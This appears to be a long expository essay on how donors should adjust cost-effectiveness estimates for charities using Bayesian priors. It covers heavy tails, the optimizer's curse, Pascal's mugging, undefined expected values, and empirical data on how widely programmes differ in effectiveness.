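An improbable result isn't always a warning, as Karnofsky's example of a random number between 1 and 10^100 showed. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) describes a way to tell when it is. We calculate how likely we were, before seeing the data, to get a result at least as improbable as the one we got. For the random number, this probability is 100%, since all the numbers are equally improbable. For Karnofsky's estimate, it is about 1.5 in a trillion with an error of 1 and 32% with an error of 10. In the second case there is no conflict, so the donor can trust the formula.

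The procedure in that paper checks the model of the data first and then the prior, to find out which is at fault. A donor with a single estimate can hardly do this, because one number isn't enough to tell a bad method from a bad prior.

The check also does little to settle how wide the prior should be. In the example with an estimate of one million and a prior median of 1, it gives 0.4%, 0.7% and 3% for the three widths. The narrow priors look a little worse, but the gap is far too small to decide between answers that differ by a factor of almost 50,000.

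*Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of results on these conflicts. The compromise at 5 is a peculiarity of the normal distribution. Suppose we replace one of the two normal distributions with a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. Far from the centre, its tail probability only halves when the distance doubles.

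If the error is Cauchy and the prior stays normal, an estimate of 10 gives a posterior mean of about 0.2. Large errors are now much more probable than large true values, so the donor largely ignores the estimate. If the prior is Cauchy and the error is normal, the posterior mean is about 9.8, and the donor largely ignores the prior. If both are Cauchy, the mean is 5 again, but about half of the probability lies near 0 and half near 10, so the donor believes that either the prior or the estimate is wrong without knowing which.

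*Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) credits Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan with finding general conditions under which the posterior rejects either the data or the prior in favour of the other. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) summarizes Dawid's 1973 result for the case in which the posterior rejects the data. As the observation becomes more extreme, the posterior expectation returns to the prior expectation. For instance, with a normal prior and a Cauchy error, an estimate of 100 gives a posterior mean of only 0.02.

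This supports Karnofsky's claim that an estimate can be too good to be true, and it doesn't require his assumption that the error grows with the estimate. But it supports his critics just as well if the prior has the heavier tail. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends heavy-tailed priors when the analyst trusts the data and wants the data to override the prior when the two conflict. Ideally, such a prior leads to much the same conclusions as a lighter-tailed one when there is no conflict.

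For charities, the prior and the error in the estimate probably both have heavy tails. Ord cited smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution as successes too large for a log-normal prior. A calculation can also leave out a step or rest on a false premise, and then there is little limit to how wrong it can be.

A simple model shows how the two tails compete. Suppose true values follow a power law with an alpha of 1.5, so that a charity 100 times as good is 1,000 times as rare. Some estimates are correct, and the rest are flukes unrelated to the truth. Consider two estimates, one 100 times as large as the other, both of which are probably flukes:

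- If large flukes are as common as small ones, the odds that the larger estimate is correct are 1,000 times lower. Since it promises 100 times as much, it is worth a tenth as much on average.
- If flukes 100 times as large are 100 times as rare, the odds are only ten times lower, and the larger estimate is worth ten times as much.

Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. In this model, he is right if flukes of every size are equally common, as they may be when a stranger can name any number. If large flukes are rarer than small ones, the prior has to fall faster still before bigger claims become worth less. (A prior that falls more slowly than X rises has an infinite mean, which causes problems of its own.)

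### The optimizer's curse

Flukes matter more when someone has searched through many options for the best one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that option is likely to be one they overestimated. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

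If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, which is the expected disappointment from choosing that option. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in the original paper's simulation of three options. When the gap between true values is one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. When the gap is three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the chance is 98%. So a donor who believes that charities differ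 enormously has less reason to worry about the curse than one who believes that they are much alike.

If 1,000 charities were all worth exactly 1 and the estimates of their worth had errors of two powers of ten, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one charity received an estimate of a million or more. A donor who heard only about that charity would be badly misled.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse inflates the forecast, but that picking the highest estimate can still be the best decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the same prior applies to every option, the adjustment shrinks them all in the same way and does not change their ranking.

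The ranking can change when some estimates are rougher than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined boxes of gold coins with an estimate written on each. One box was correctly labeled 50. Nine others each held 45 coins, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated those nine labels at random, the highest was 60, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have received 45 coins instead of 50.

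Smith and Winkler's remedy is the Bayesian adjustment that Karnofsky later proposed for charities. The donor adjusts each estimate separately, using a formula that doesn't depend on the number of options. If the prior is right, the option with the highest posterior mean will on average be as good as expected.

If the prior is too wide, though, some of the curse remains. In the example with an estimate of one million, a donor whose prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one power of ten expects the charity to be worth 130. If charities really vary by only half a power of ten, charities with that estimate are worth 4 on average. A donor whose prior is too narrow will instead pass over charities that are as good as they look.

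Statisticians often infer the width of the prior from the estimates themselves, a method called hierarchical modelling. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. When most of the variance comes from error, a small mistake about the size of the errors changes the prior a lot. For example, if estimates for many charities have a standard deviation of 2.24 powers of ten and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the true values have a standard deviation of about 1. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2.2 instead, that of the true values is only about 0.4.

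### Counting the prior twice

All of these adjustments assume that the estimate is a raw measurement. Kaas's double-counting objection was that it often isn't. He quoted a commenter, Oscar Cunningham, who said that readers should adjust an estimate only to the extent that their prior differs from the author's.

Suppose an analyst with Karnofsky's prior gets a raw result of 10 with an error of 1, and reports the posterior mean of 5. A donor with the same prior should accept the 5. Treating it as a raw result would apply the prior twice and reduce it to 2.5. If the analyst's prior had a standard deviation of 2, the analyst would report 8, and the donor should lower it to 5, not the 4 they would get by treating 8 as a raw result. To do this, the donor needs to know the analyst's prior or the raw result.

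Karnofsky had answered a version of this in 2011. He had examined many cost-effectiveness estimates, including those of the Copenhagen Consensus and the Poverty Action Lab, and had "never once seen a formalized adjustment of this kind". That is good evidence that nobody had applied his formula, but weaker evidence about informal adjustments, which Kaas argued are enough to cause double counting. An analyst who drops a line of reasoning because its result seems too good to be true has already used a prior.

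Critics urged GiveWell to model uncertainty more explicitly to avoid the optimizer's curse. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it already mostly deals with the curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically instead of taking the data at face value, though it admitted that it does not always do so. A donor who applied a full Bayesian adjustment to GiveWell's final figures would therefore count much of that scepticism twice.

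The size of the error from adjusting twice depends on how rough the estimate is. With a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of one power of ten, the first adjustment reduces an estimate of one million to 16, and a second would reduce it to below 2. Changing the width of the prior can have a far larger effect, moving the answer from 4 to 200,000.

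## Heavy tails and expected values that break down

The calculations so far use the standard deviation to measure a prior's width. That works for normal and log-normal priors, because the centre and standard deviation determine the whole tail. It doesn't work for power laws. Many power laws have an infinite standard deviation, yet a donor should give claims of huge impact far more weight under some of them than under others.

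### Why variance is the wrong measure

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas tried a power law with a minimum of 10 and an alpha of 1.5 for the number of lives a charity saves with $1 million. Under this distribution, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, about what bed nets achieve. One in a million saves at least 100,000, the level Kaas imagined for existential-risk work.

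For a power law with minimum m and an alpha above 1,

mean = αm/(α − 1)

share of the mean from values above X = (m/X)^(α − 1)

The average charity in Kaas's example saves 30 lives, and the one-in-a-million charities contribute only 1% of that average. The variance is still infinite, because it depends on the squares of the values, which grow faster than the probabilities fall.

Suppose no charity can save more than a million lives. The mean is then 29.9 and the standard deviation is about 300. If we raise the limit to 10^16 lives, the mean becomes 30 and the standard deviation about 97,000. The added outcomes increase the standard deviation more than 300-fold but hardly change the number of lives a donor should expect to save.

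Every prior in the next table has a minimum of 10 and an infinite variance.

| Alpha | Chance of saving more than 100,000 lives | Mean | Share of the mean from above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 20 | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 1 in a million | 30 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 25,000 | 110 | 40% |
| 1.01 | 1 in 11,000 | 1,010 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | infinite | undefined |

Karnofsky and Kaas are really arguing about the last column. It depends on how fast the tail falls, which the variance can't tell us.

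### What changes at alpha 1

Karnofsky's test requires the chance of an impact of at least X to fall faster than X rises. A power law passes only if α is above 1. Each further power of ten in impact contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the one before. When α is 1.5, that is about a third as much, so the contributions soon become small. When α is 1, every power of ten contributes the same amount, and when α is below 1, the contributions grow.

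The mean of such a prior is finite only if there is a largest possible outcome. With an alpha of 1 and a minimum of 10 lives, a limit of 10^16 lives gives a mean of about 350, and a limit of 10^30 gives about 670. With an alpha of 0.5, the same two limits give about 300 million and 3 quadrillion. When alpha is below 1, the mean depends almost entirely on the chosen limit, which is what people know least about in the far future.

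Karnofsky expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that passes the test, and he expected "major strange and problematic implications" from any prior that fails it. Kaas disputed the first claim using his own prior, which has an alpha of 1.5 and passes the test. A donor with that prior only needs to find a list of 100 charities that includes the one in a million that saves 100,000 lives, since a one-in-100 chance of saving 100,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 1,000 for certain.

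To raise the probability from one in a million to one in 100, the donor needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if the charity is that good as if it isn't. Kaas thought evidence that strong was possible. When we meet a friend in a foreign country, the prior odds against it being that person may be billions to one, but we recognise them at once.

A face is unusually good evidence, however, because very few strangers look exactly like a friend. A wrong calculation about extinction can look a lot like a right one. Kaas's example shows that a prior can pass Karnofsky's test and still leave room for existential-risk work, but it doesn't show that the evidence for that work is good enough.

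How much evidence a donor needs also depends on alpha. If two claims both remain improbable, the one that is 100 times as large needs evidence 100^(α − 1) times as strong to be worth as much. That is 10 times as strong if alpha is 1.5, 1.6 times as strong if it is 1.1, and no stronger if it is 1.

Log-normal priors always pass the test eventually, but sometimes only at values far above the median. If the standard deviation is s powers of ten, contributions to the mean keep growing until about 2.3s² powers of ten above the median, and half of the mean comes from beyond that point. If s is 1, the point is 200 times the median, and about 1% of charities lie beyond it. If s is 2, it is 1.6 billion times the median, and only one charity in 500,000 lies beyond it. Up to that point, a wide log-normal prior acts much like a power law with an alpha below 1.

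### Doubt about the width itself

Nobody knows which shape is right, and a donor's prior should reflect that doubt. Suppose a donor puts 99% probability on a log-normal prior with a median of 10 lives and a standard deviation of half a power of ten, and 1% on Kaas's power law. Under the log-normal prior alone, the chance that a charity saves more than 100,000 lives is about one in 1.6 quadrillion, because 100,000 is eight standard deviations above the median. Under the mixture, the chance is one in 100 million.

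Nearly all of that chance comes from the power law. Far enough out, the component with the heaviest tail always accounts for nearly all of the mixture's probability, however little weight it has. If one component has an infinite mean, the whole mixture does too, even if the donor gives that component only a one-in-a-trillion chance.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) showed that tails also thicken when someone is sure of a distribution's shape and unsure only of its width. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation s. Weitzman starts with a prior for s proportional to s^(−k), which treats all units of measurement alike. After n observations, the prediction for the next one is an average of normal curves with different values of s, weighted by the posterior for s.

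This average is a Student-t distribution, whose density far from the centre falls as the distance to the power of −(n + k), where n is the number of observations. More data make the tail thinner, but it stays heavier than a normal tail for any finite n. With ten observations and k equal to 1, the chance of a value more than seven sample standard deviations above the mean is about one in 54,000, compared with less than one in 700 billion for a normal distribution. After 100 observations the chance is about one in 7 billion, still roughly 100 times the normal figure.

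The difference becomes critical when the normally distributed quantity is a logarithm, as it is in Weitzman's model and in a log-normal prior over charities. Suppose a donor knows the median charity's impact and estimates the spread from a sample of charities, starting from Weitzman's prior for s. Each step up the scale multiplies the number of lives by ten, but the probability falls only as a power of the number of steps. The expected number of lives is therefore infinite, whether the sample contains ten charities or ten thousand.

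The donor can avoid this by choosing a prior for s that makes very large values of s much less likely. Weitzman replied that the answer, though finite, then depends on assumptions that nobody can check. For instance, a 1% chance that the standard deviation is two powers of ten adds about 400 times the median to the mean. A 1% chance that it is four powers of ten adds about 3 × 10^16 times the median. (A donor who somehow knew the mean wouldn't have this problem, but Weitzman's argument is a reason to doubt that anyone could learn it from a sample.)

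Weitzman applied his result to climate change. He assumed a 5% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and stressed that these were very crude guesses. He then asked how much consumption people should give up today to secure one more unit in the future. To keep the answer finite, he set a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much society values its own survival. His "dismal theorem" is that the answer grows without limit as society values its survival more, however much data people have.

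### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explains that heavy tails alone are not enough, because near-total losses must also be unboundedly bad and people must be sufficiently risk-averse. In his simplified model, the expected benefit of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if the measure of risk aversion is at least one more than the alpha of economic losses.

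Nordhaus estimated the tail exponent, alpha, from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and about 2.4 for the very worst. With an alpha of 3, expected utility diverges only if risk aversion is at least 4, which he thought was higher than people normally show. Weitzman's examples use a risk aversion of 2. Nordhaus also used ice cores to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't warm the world by more than about 12°C.

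Weitzman answered Nordhaus's 2009 critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Nordhaus objected to a utility function that he used in his own climate model. The results of that model depend on assumptions about the damage at temperatures nobody has experienced. Weitzman cared more about this general dependence on assumptions than about the mathematics of his theorem.

Weitzman has the better argument about unprecedented events. Nordhaus's data include wars and revolutions but no collapse of the whole world economy, so they provide little evidence of how likely one is. But Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they make no difference to which policy is best, however terrible they are. A donor likewise needs to know how much a gift changes the tail.

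### Pascal's mugging

With some priors, even a stranger's unsupported promise can dominate a decision. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues a story by Nick Bostrom in which a man called Pascal meets a stranger who claims to have magical powers. The stranger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which he values at one day of happy life. Pascal gives the stranger one chance in ten quadrillion of being honest, so the offer has an expected value of 100 days. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the stranger could have promised more days.

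Russell asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and the other half 10^−20, and Pascal can't tell them apart. The average chance is about 5 × 10^−17, so he should halve an estimate of 10^−16 but multiply an estimate of 10^−20 by about 5,000.

If muggers tailor their promises to Pascal's estimate, he should refuse some who seem relatively honest and accept offers from the most suspicious ones. This odd result follows from the assumption that he can err in both directions. Russell's more realistic models give larger but always finite discounts, so Pascal should still accept a large enough promise.

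The mugging is especially hard to avoid with a prior that favours short descriptions. Ray Solomonoff proposed one that makes a hypothesis about half as likely for each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that produces it. His prior is attractive because it rewards simplicity without ruling out anything a computer could simulate.

But some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. Kaas's example is 3^^^3, a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing about 7.6 trillion threes. If a 200-bit program can describe a world with that many lives at stake, Solomonoff's prior gives that world a probability of around 10^−60, which is not nearly small enough to offset 3^^^3. Most numbers of that size have no short description and get almost no probability, but the few exceptions dominate the expected value.

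Peter de Blanc proved a general version of this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In his model, an agent chooses a number, and an unknown environment turns it into another number, which determines the agent's utility. The agent gives some probability to every computable environment that fits a finite record of past results. These probabilities needn't be computable, but each must exceed some positive, computable lower bound. If the absolute value of the utility is always at least that of some computable function that grows without limit, the expected utility of every choice is undefined.

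This happens because the largest number that programs of a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function. The probabilities can't fall fast enough to offset that growth, because they have a computable lower bound. Infinitely many environments therefore have payoffs larger than one divided by their probability. Each of them changes the sum by at least 1, so the sum doesn't converge.

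More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many environments fit any finite record. Someone can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving most environments zero probability, but then no evidence could convince them that they live in one of them.

Kaas considered several other ways to avoid concluding that we should pay. The good and bad effects of paying might cancel out, but he saw no reason for them to cancel exactly. Robin Hanson suggested that a claim to affect vast numbers of people deserves a correspondingly low prior. Karnofsky rejected any prior that implies we should pay.

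### Wilkinson's argument

Expected values can also break down without a mugger. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), shows that four claims lead to an absurd conclusion:

1. A life has the same value whenever and wherever someone lives it.
2. One outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of the lives in it is at least as great.
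3. Expected value alone determines which risky options are better.
4. The value of the future has an undefined expected value, whatever anyone does.

If all four are true, no available option is better than another, or even exactly as good as itself, so saving a child is no better than doing nothing.

An expected value can be undefined even if every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is 2^n/n if n is odd and −2^n/n if n is even. The contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 and so on, and we can get any total by adding them in a different order.

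The blog post *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* used the Pasadena game in 2021 to attack longtermist reasoning. If ordering a pizza has even a tiny chance of leading to a Pasadena game, the expected value of ordering it is undefined. The post's author blamed the idea that we must assign a probability to everything. Critics said this argument would also rule out probabilities for dice or for the number of guests at a party. The author replied that we can keep probabilities wherever they are useful.

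Wilkinson bases the fourth claim on a model of the very distant future rather than on the game, because someone might reasonably give the game no chance of ever taking place. In the model, life survives past the point at which our evidence runs out and spreads to places that the expansion of the universe eventually isolates from one another. In any given period, each cluster of life may die out or create a new one, and creating one is at least as likely as dying out. No single disaster can destroy every cluster. The value of the future is then proportional to the sum of the years that each cluster exists, and it may be positive or negative.

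For his analysis, Wilkinson replaces this model with a simpler one, the Aquila game, in which the probability density falls as |v|^(−3/2) when |v| is large, where v is an outcome's value. Both tails have an alpha of 0.5, so the positive half of the expected value is infinite, the negative half is minus infinity, and their sum is undefined.

The total has an alpha of 0.5 only if births and deaths of clusters are equally likely, in which case the clusters all die out eventually. If births are more likely than deaths, there is some chance that the clusters never die out, which would make the total infinite, and Wilkinson excludes infinite values. If deaths outnumber births by d per cluster per year, each cluster leads to an average of 1/d cluster-years, which is finite.

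But nobody knows d. If someone thinks every value of d between zero and 1% is equally likely, the average of 1/d is infinite, and Wilkinson's problem returns. As in Weitzman's theorem, uncertainty about a parameter is enough to create the heavy tail.

Wilkinson expects three objections. Endless growth may be physically impossible, one event might destroy all the clusters, and good futures may be more likely than bad ones. He answers the first two by saying that we can't be certain of either, and any chance that the model is right makes the overall expected value undefined. He accepts the third and gives the two tails different weights, but the expected value is still undefined.

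His reply to the first objection is weaker for someone who is certain that value has some upper limit, because the expected value is then finite. But with an alpha of 0.5 and more weight on one tail, the expected value grows as the square root of the limit, so raising the limit from 10^16 to 10^30 lives multiplies it by ten million.

### Extending expected value theory

Wilkinson wants to keep the first two claims and replace the third with a stronger theory that agrees with expected value theory wherever expected values exist. He tests the candidates on five decisions: choosing between two breakfast cereals that make no difference to the future, saving a life today, improving future lives, reducing extinction risk, and doing several of these at once.

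One existing theory lines up the possible results of two options from worst to best and averages the differences between them. It ranks saving a life above doing nothing, because every result improves by the same amount. But when the chance of survival changes, the average difference is undefined, so the theory cannot evaluate changes in extinction risk. Another theory uses the average result of many repeated trials, and it fails in all five cases because the average of many Aquila games never converges.

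Wilkinson's own proposal is to cut off the best and worst results, removing the same small probability from each end. We then calculate the expected value of what is left and see what it approaches as the cuts get smaller. A perfectly balanced Aquila game gets a value of zero, as it intuitively should. To compare two options, we line up their results as before, make the cuts, and average the differences. This method can handle all five cases.

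Comparing options by cutting equal probabilities from both ends of their distributions violates Independence, a standard principle of rational choice, because mixing both options with the same third option can change which one is better. Cutting equal probabilities may also seem arbitrary, although Wilkinson argues that no other way of cutting treats all balanced gambles correctly.

Under the proposal, if good futures have the heavier weight, any increase in the chance of survival, however tiny, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. With an alpha of 0.5, each halving of the amount of probability we cut off doubles the value of the increase, so repeated halving eventually takes it past any fixed amount. If bad futures have the heavier weight, the same increase is worse than any finite harm. With a tail this heavy, the result depends only on whether the future is more likely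 to be good or bad. Wilkinson suspects that any faithful extension of expected value theory will have this consequence.

### Bounded utility and sensitivity to risk

We could avoid these problems by giving up the idea that twice as much value is always twice as important. A bounded utility function limits how much any outcome can count, so every expected utility is finite. The mugger's argument then fails, and de Blanc's theorem no longer applies.

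But the choice then depends on the bound, as it depended before on the width of the prior. The gift to the research group has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 lives. If no outcome can count for more than a billion lives, the gift is worth at most one life, and the nets are far better. If the bound is 10 trillion lives, the gift may be worth up to 10,000 lives, and the research group is the better choice. A donor who can't justify a particular prior will probably find it just as hard to justify a particular bound.

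A milder option is to let utility grow without limit, but more slowly than value. Wilkinson considers a function that reduces the importance of very good and very bad outcomes, and suggests the square root of value as an example. In the Aquila game, taking the square root raises alpha from 0.5 to 1, which still leaves the expected utility undefined. A cube root raises alpha to 1.5, which is enough to define it. But for any unbounded utility function, some distributions have tails heavy enough to make the expected utility infinite or undefined.

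Wilkinson also doubts that this attitude to risk has any justification beyond solving the problem. People would have to avoid risk when outcomes are good and seek it when outcomes are bad, whatever their own preferences. He thinks there are strong arguments for being neutral about risk when comparing outcomes morally.

### Tarsney's use of background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed comparing options by stochastic dominance, which doesn't require calculating expected values. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some levels it is more likely. Almost everyone agrees that we shouldn't choose an option when another one dominates it.

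If we look only at their direct effects, neither of the donor's gifts dominates the other, because the nets are more likely to save at least 1,000 lives and the research group is more likely to save 10^16. But Tarsney points out that the total value of the world also depends on many things the donor can't affect. If the donor is uncertain enough about those, the research group can dominate.

Suppose the value of everything else follows a Cauchy distribution, with half of the probability within a trillion lives of the centre. The nets help the world reach a given level only if everything else falls short of it by 1,000 lives or less, which is extremely unlikely. The research group has only a one-in-a-billion chance of success, but success makes up for a shortfall of up to 10^16 lives. The research group is therefore more likely to help the world reach any given level. If half of the probability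 lay within a billion lives of the centre instead, the nets would be more likely to help at some levels, and neither gift would dominate.

As a rough rule, the background uncertainty has to be larger than the certain benefit divided by the probability of the large one. Here that is 1,000 lives divided by a one-in-a-billion probability, or a trillion lives. The tails also have to be heavy, because with a normal distribution, however wide, the nets have the better chance of exceeding some very low levels.

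A wide prior can therefore support the option with the higher expected value even if the expected value of the whole future is undefined. It also leaves us free to refuse gambles with an extremely small chance of success, which was one of Tarsney's aims, but the wider the background uncertainty is, the smaller that chance has to be. By the rough rule, Pascal may refuse to hand over his wallet only if his background uncertainty is below about 10^16 days, or 400 billion lifetimes. If he is unsure about trillions of future lives, accepting the mugger's offer dominates refusing it.

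Stochastic dominance also leaves open whether preventing extinction is better than doing nothing, the comparison that matters most to the research group. If survival could lead to a terrible future as well as a wonderful one, then in Wilkinson's model preventing extinction raises the chance of both the best and the worst outcomes, so neither option dominates.

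## What past actions and programmes show

One way to choose the width of a prior is to look at how much past actions varied in the good they did. That requires a reference class, the group of past cases used to set the prior.

### Which cases to count

In GiveWell's August 2011 post, Karnofsky listed several possible starting points for what to expect of a deworming charity: the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity of any kind and the average altruistic expenditure. In November he told his critics that he considered "the set of all giving opportunities" an important class. He had looked into many of them and, to some degree, applied what he had seen to sectors he hadn't examined.

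A class this broad makes excellent charities look very rare, because it is full of organisations that aren't trying to do the most good per dollar. A commenter on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* remarked that not being a donkey sanctuary is evidence in a charity's favour. Another pointed out that we can put such evidence into either the prior or the likelihood, so we can't call a prior reasonable without saying which population it describes.

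Suppose ten of a million charities are extraordinary, and a thousand of the million, including all ten, publish a serious calculation claiming vast impact. If we start from all million, the prior for a given charity is one in 100,000. An extraordinary charity is about 1,000 times as likely as any other to publish such a calculation, so publishing one raises the probability to 1%. If we start from the thousand that publish, the prior is already 1% and the calculation doesn't change it.

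Both routes are correct. The mistake is to take the prior from the million and then treat the calculation as weak evidence because "anyone can write one", which leaves the chance near one in 100,000. Kaas suspected sceptics of something like this. If the prior is low because most charities are feel-good local ones, he argued, the likelihood should bring it back up, because those charities don't produce plausible calculations of enormous impact. (They might start to if donors rewarded it.)

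One reader of GiveWell's post proposed avoiding the choice by giving every charity an equal chance of being the best. Karnofsky rejected this because it ignores what people have learned from experience, including what they can't write down.

### An attempt to fit a prior to health data

In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) looked for a prior that could cover everything from cash transfers to reducing existential risk. He began with the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 handbook that estimates the cost per year of healthy life for about 100 health programmes. It is the source of the $3.40 deworming figure that Crouch and Karnofsky argued about. The costs range from about $1 to $10,000 and appear to roughly follow a log-normal distribution.

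Dickens gave four reasons not to rely on this. There were too few programmes to show the distribution's shape, they all concerned health, somebody had already thought them worth evaluating, and the estimates might be wrong. He thought a proper data set would take a team of researchers several years to build.

Theory didn't settle the distribution's shape either. Dickens rejected a normal distribution because the model behind it described all possible actions, including pointless ones that nobody would consider. He weakly preferred a log-normal one because he assumed that effects multiply as they spread, though he also found a power law intuitive.

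So he worked backwards from his own judgements. He set the value of a dollar donated to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, at 1 and made that the median of his prior. The table shows what happens to three larger estimates, whose errors he assigned standard deviations of 0.3, 0.8 and 2 powers of ten.

| Prior | Bednets (estimate 11) | Animal campaign (estimate 20,000) | Existential risk (estimate 10^40) |
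|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 1 | 9.0 | 420 | 10^8 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 10 | 2,200 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Power law, alpha 3 | 6.8 | 34 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Power law, alpha 1.5 | 8.5 | 740 | 6 × 10^30 |

Dickens would have traded $1 for bednets against $6 to $8 for GiveDirectly. The first and fourth rows come closest to that, and they also gave the answers he found most reasonable for the animal campaign. But they differ by a factor of hundreds of trillions on existential risk. (His log-normal figures are posterior medians, while his power-law figures are means. The mean in the first row would be about 420 instead of 225, which hardly narrows the gap.)

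Dickens chose a log-normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, largely because he couldn't believe that giving $1 to AI safety was worth as much as giving $94 quadrillion to GiveDirectly. That is a judgement about the question the prior was supposed to help answer. It also compares the long-run effects of the AI safety donation with only the direct effects of the GiveDirectly donation, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

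The size of the errors matters as much as the prior. Dickens first gave the existential-risk estimate an error of 4 powers of ten, then cut it to 2 after realising he had counted the same overoptimism in both the error and the prior. That correction raises the answer in the first row from about 4 to 225.

Shulman objected that if a model assumes a fixed shape for the distribution, no evidence can change that shape, whatever astronomers discover about how long the Earth will stay habitable or what other stars could support. Shulman wanted a mixture of several shapes, with weights that change as evidence comes in. Dickens agreed that a prior with 90% on the log-normal shape and 10% on a power law would give much more weight to high estimates. If the power law has an alpha of 3, the mixture gives about 9 × 10^16 for existential risk, the same as the power law alone, because an estimate of 10^40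 is so much more likely under a power law than under a log-normal.

Dickens also proposed using different prior medians for different causes: 1 for the global poor, 10 for future humans and 100 for wild animals. He argued that powerful people neglect some groups, which leaves those groups easier to help. Shulman objected that this gives special treatment to one kind of evidence about neglect. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 and the estimate's error is 2, raising the median tenfold makes the final answer 8.7 times as large, while raising the estimate tenfold makes it only 1.15 times as large. Evidence that a cause is neglected therefore affects the answer far more when it is included in the prior than when it is included in the estimate.

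### Newer measurements

80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) provides better data on how widely programmes differ. It compares the 2006 handbook with several other collections. The last column below gives each collection's standard deviation, calculated from the ratio of the mean to the median on the assumption that the collection is log-normal.

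| Collection | Average of the best 2.5% ÷ median | Standard deviation, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, 2006 handbook | 52 | 0.8 |
| Health in poor countries, third edition | 38 | 0.7 |
| Health in poor countries, World Health Organization | 25 | 0.6 |
| Public health in the UK | 120 | 0.9 |
| US social policies that do some good | 68 | 0.7 |
| Schooling in low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 1.0 |
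| Cutting greenhouse gases | 18 | 0.6 |

The results agree surprisingly well for such different fields. But about 19% of the US social policies did harm, and the sizes of those harms were also heavy-tailed. A log-normal prior leaves out these outcomes because it allows only positive values.

The development programmes in a collection called AidGrade have roughly normally distributed effects, but this may not be a real counterexample. AidGrade doesn't divide the effects by the programmes' costs, and it counts a 20% cut in colds the same as a 20% cut in cancer. In the handbook, dividing by cost makes the spread wider.

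If these figures are used as the width of a prior, even the small differences between them matter for extreme estimates. With Dickens's figures for existential risk, a standard deviation of 0.6 gives a posterior median of about 2,000, and a standard deviation of 1.0 gives 100 million. The collections also hold at most a few hundred programmes each, so they can't show how common a one-in-a-million programme is. 80,000 Hours notes that log-normal distributions and power laws are hard to tell apart in data like these.

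Much of the measured spread is error. The economist Eva Vivalt found that a typical study's result differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. In UK schooling, the best programmes are only 2.3 times as good as the median. Most of those figures combine many studies, which should reduce error, but the collection is also less varied. The researcher Greg Lewis calculated that the top programmes are about half as good as they look if estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth. 80,000 Hours repeated his calculation with a correlation of 0.5 and got a fiftyfold reduction.

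The 2006 handbook estimated that bednets provided 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, which put them eighth on its list. GiveWell's 2022 figures imply about 6. Part of this fifteenfold fall occurred because donors had already funded the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to the original estimate being too high. The new figure is barely above the handbook's median of 5, though the true median would be lower if the handbook's other estimates were also too high.

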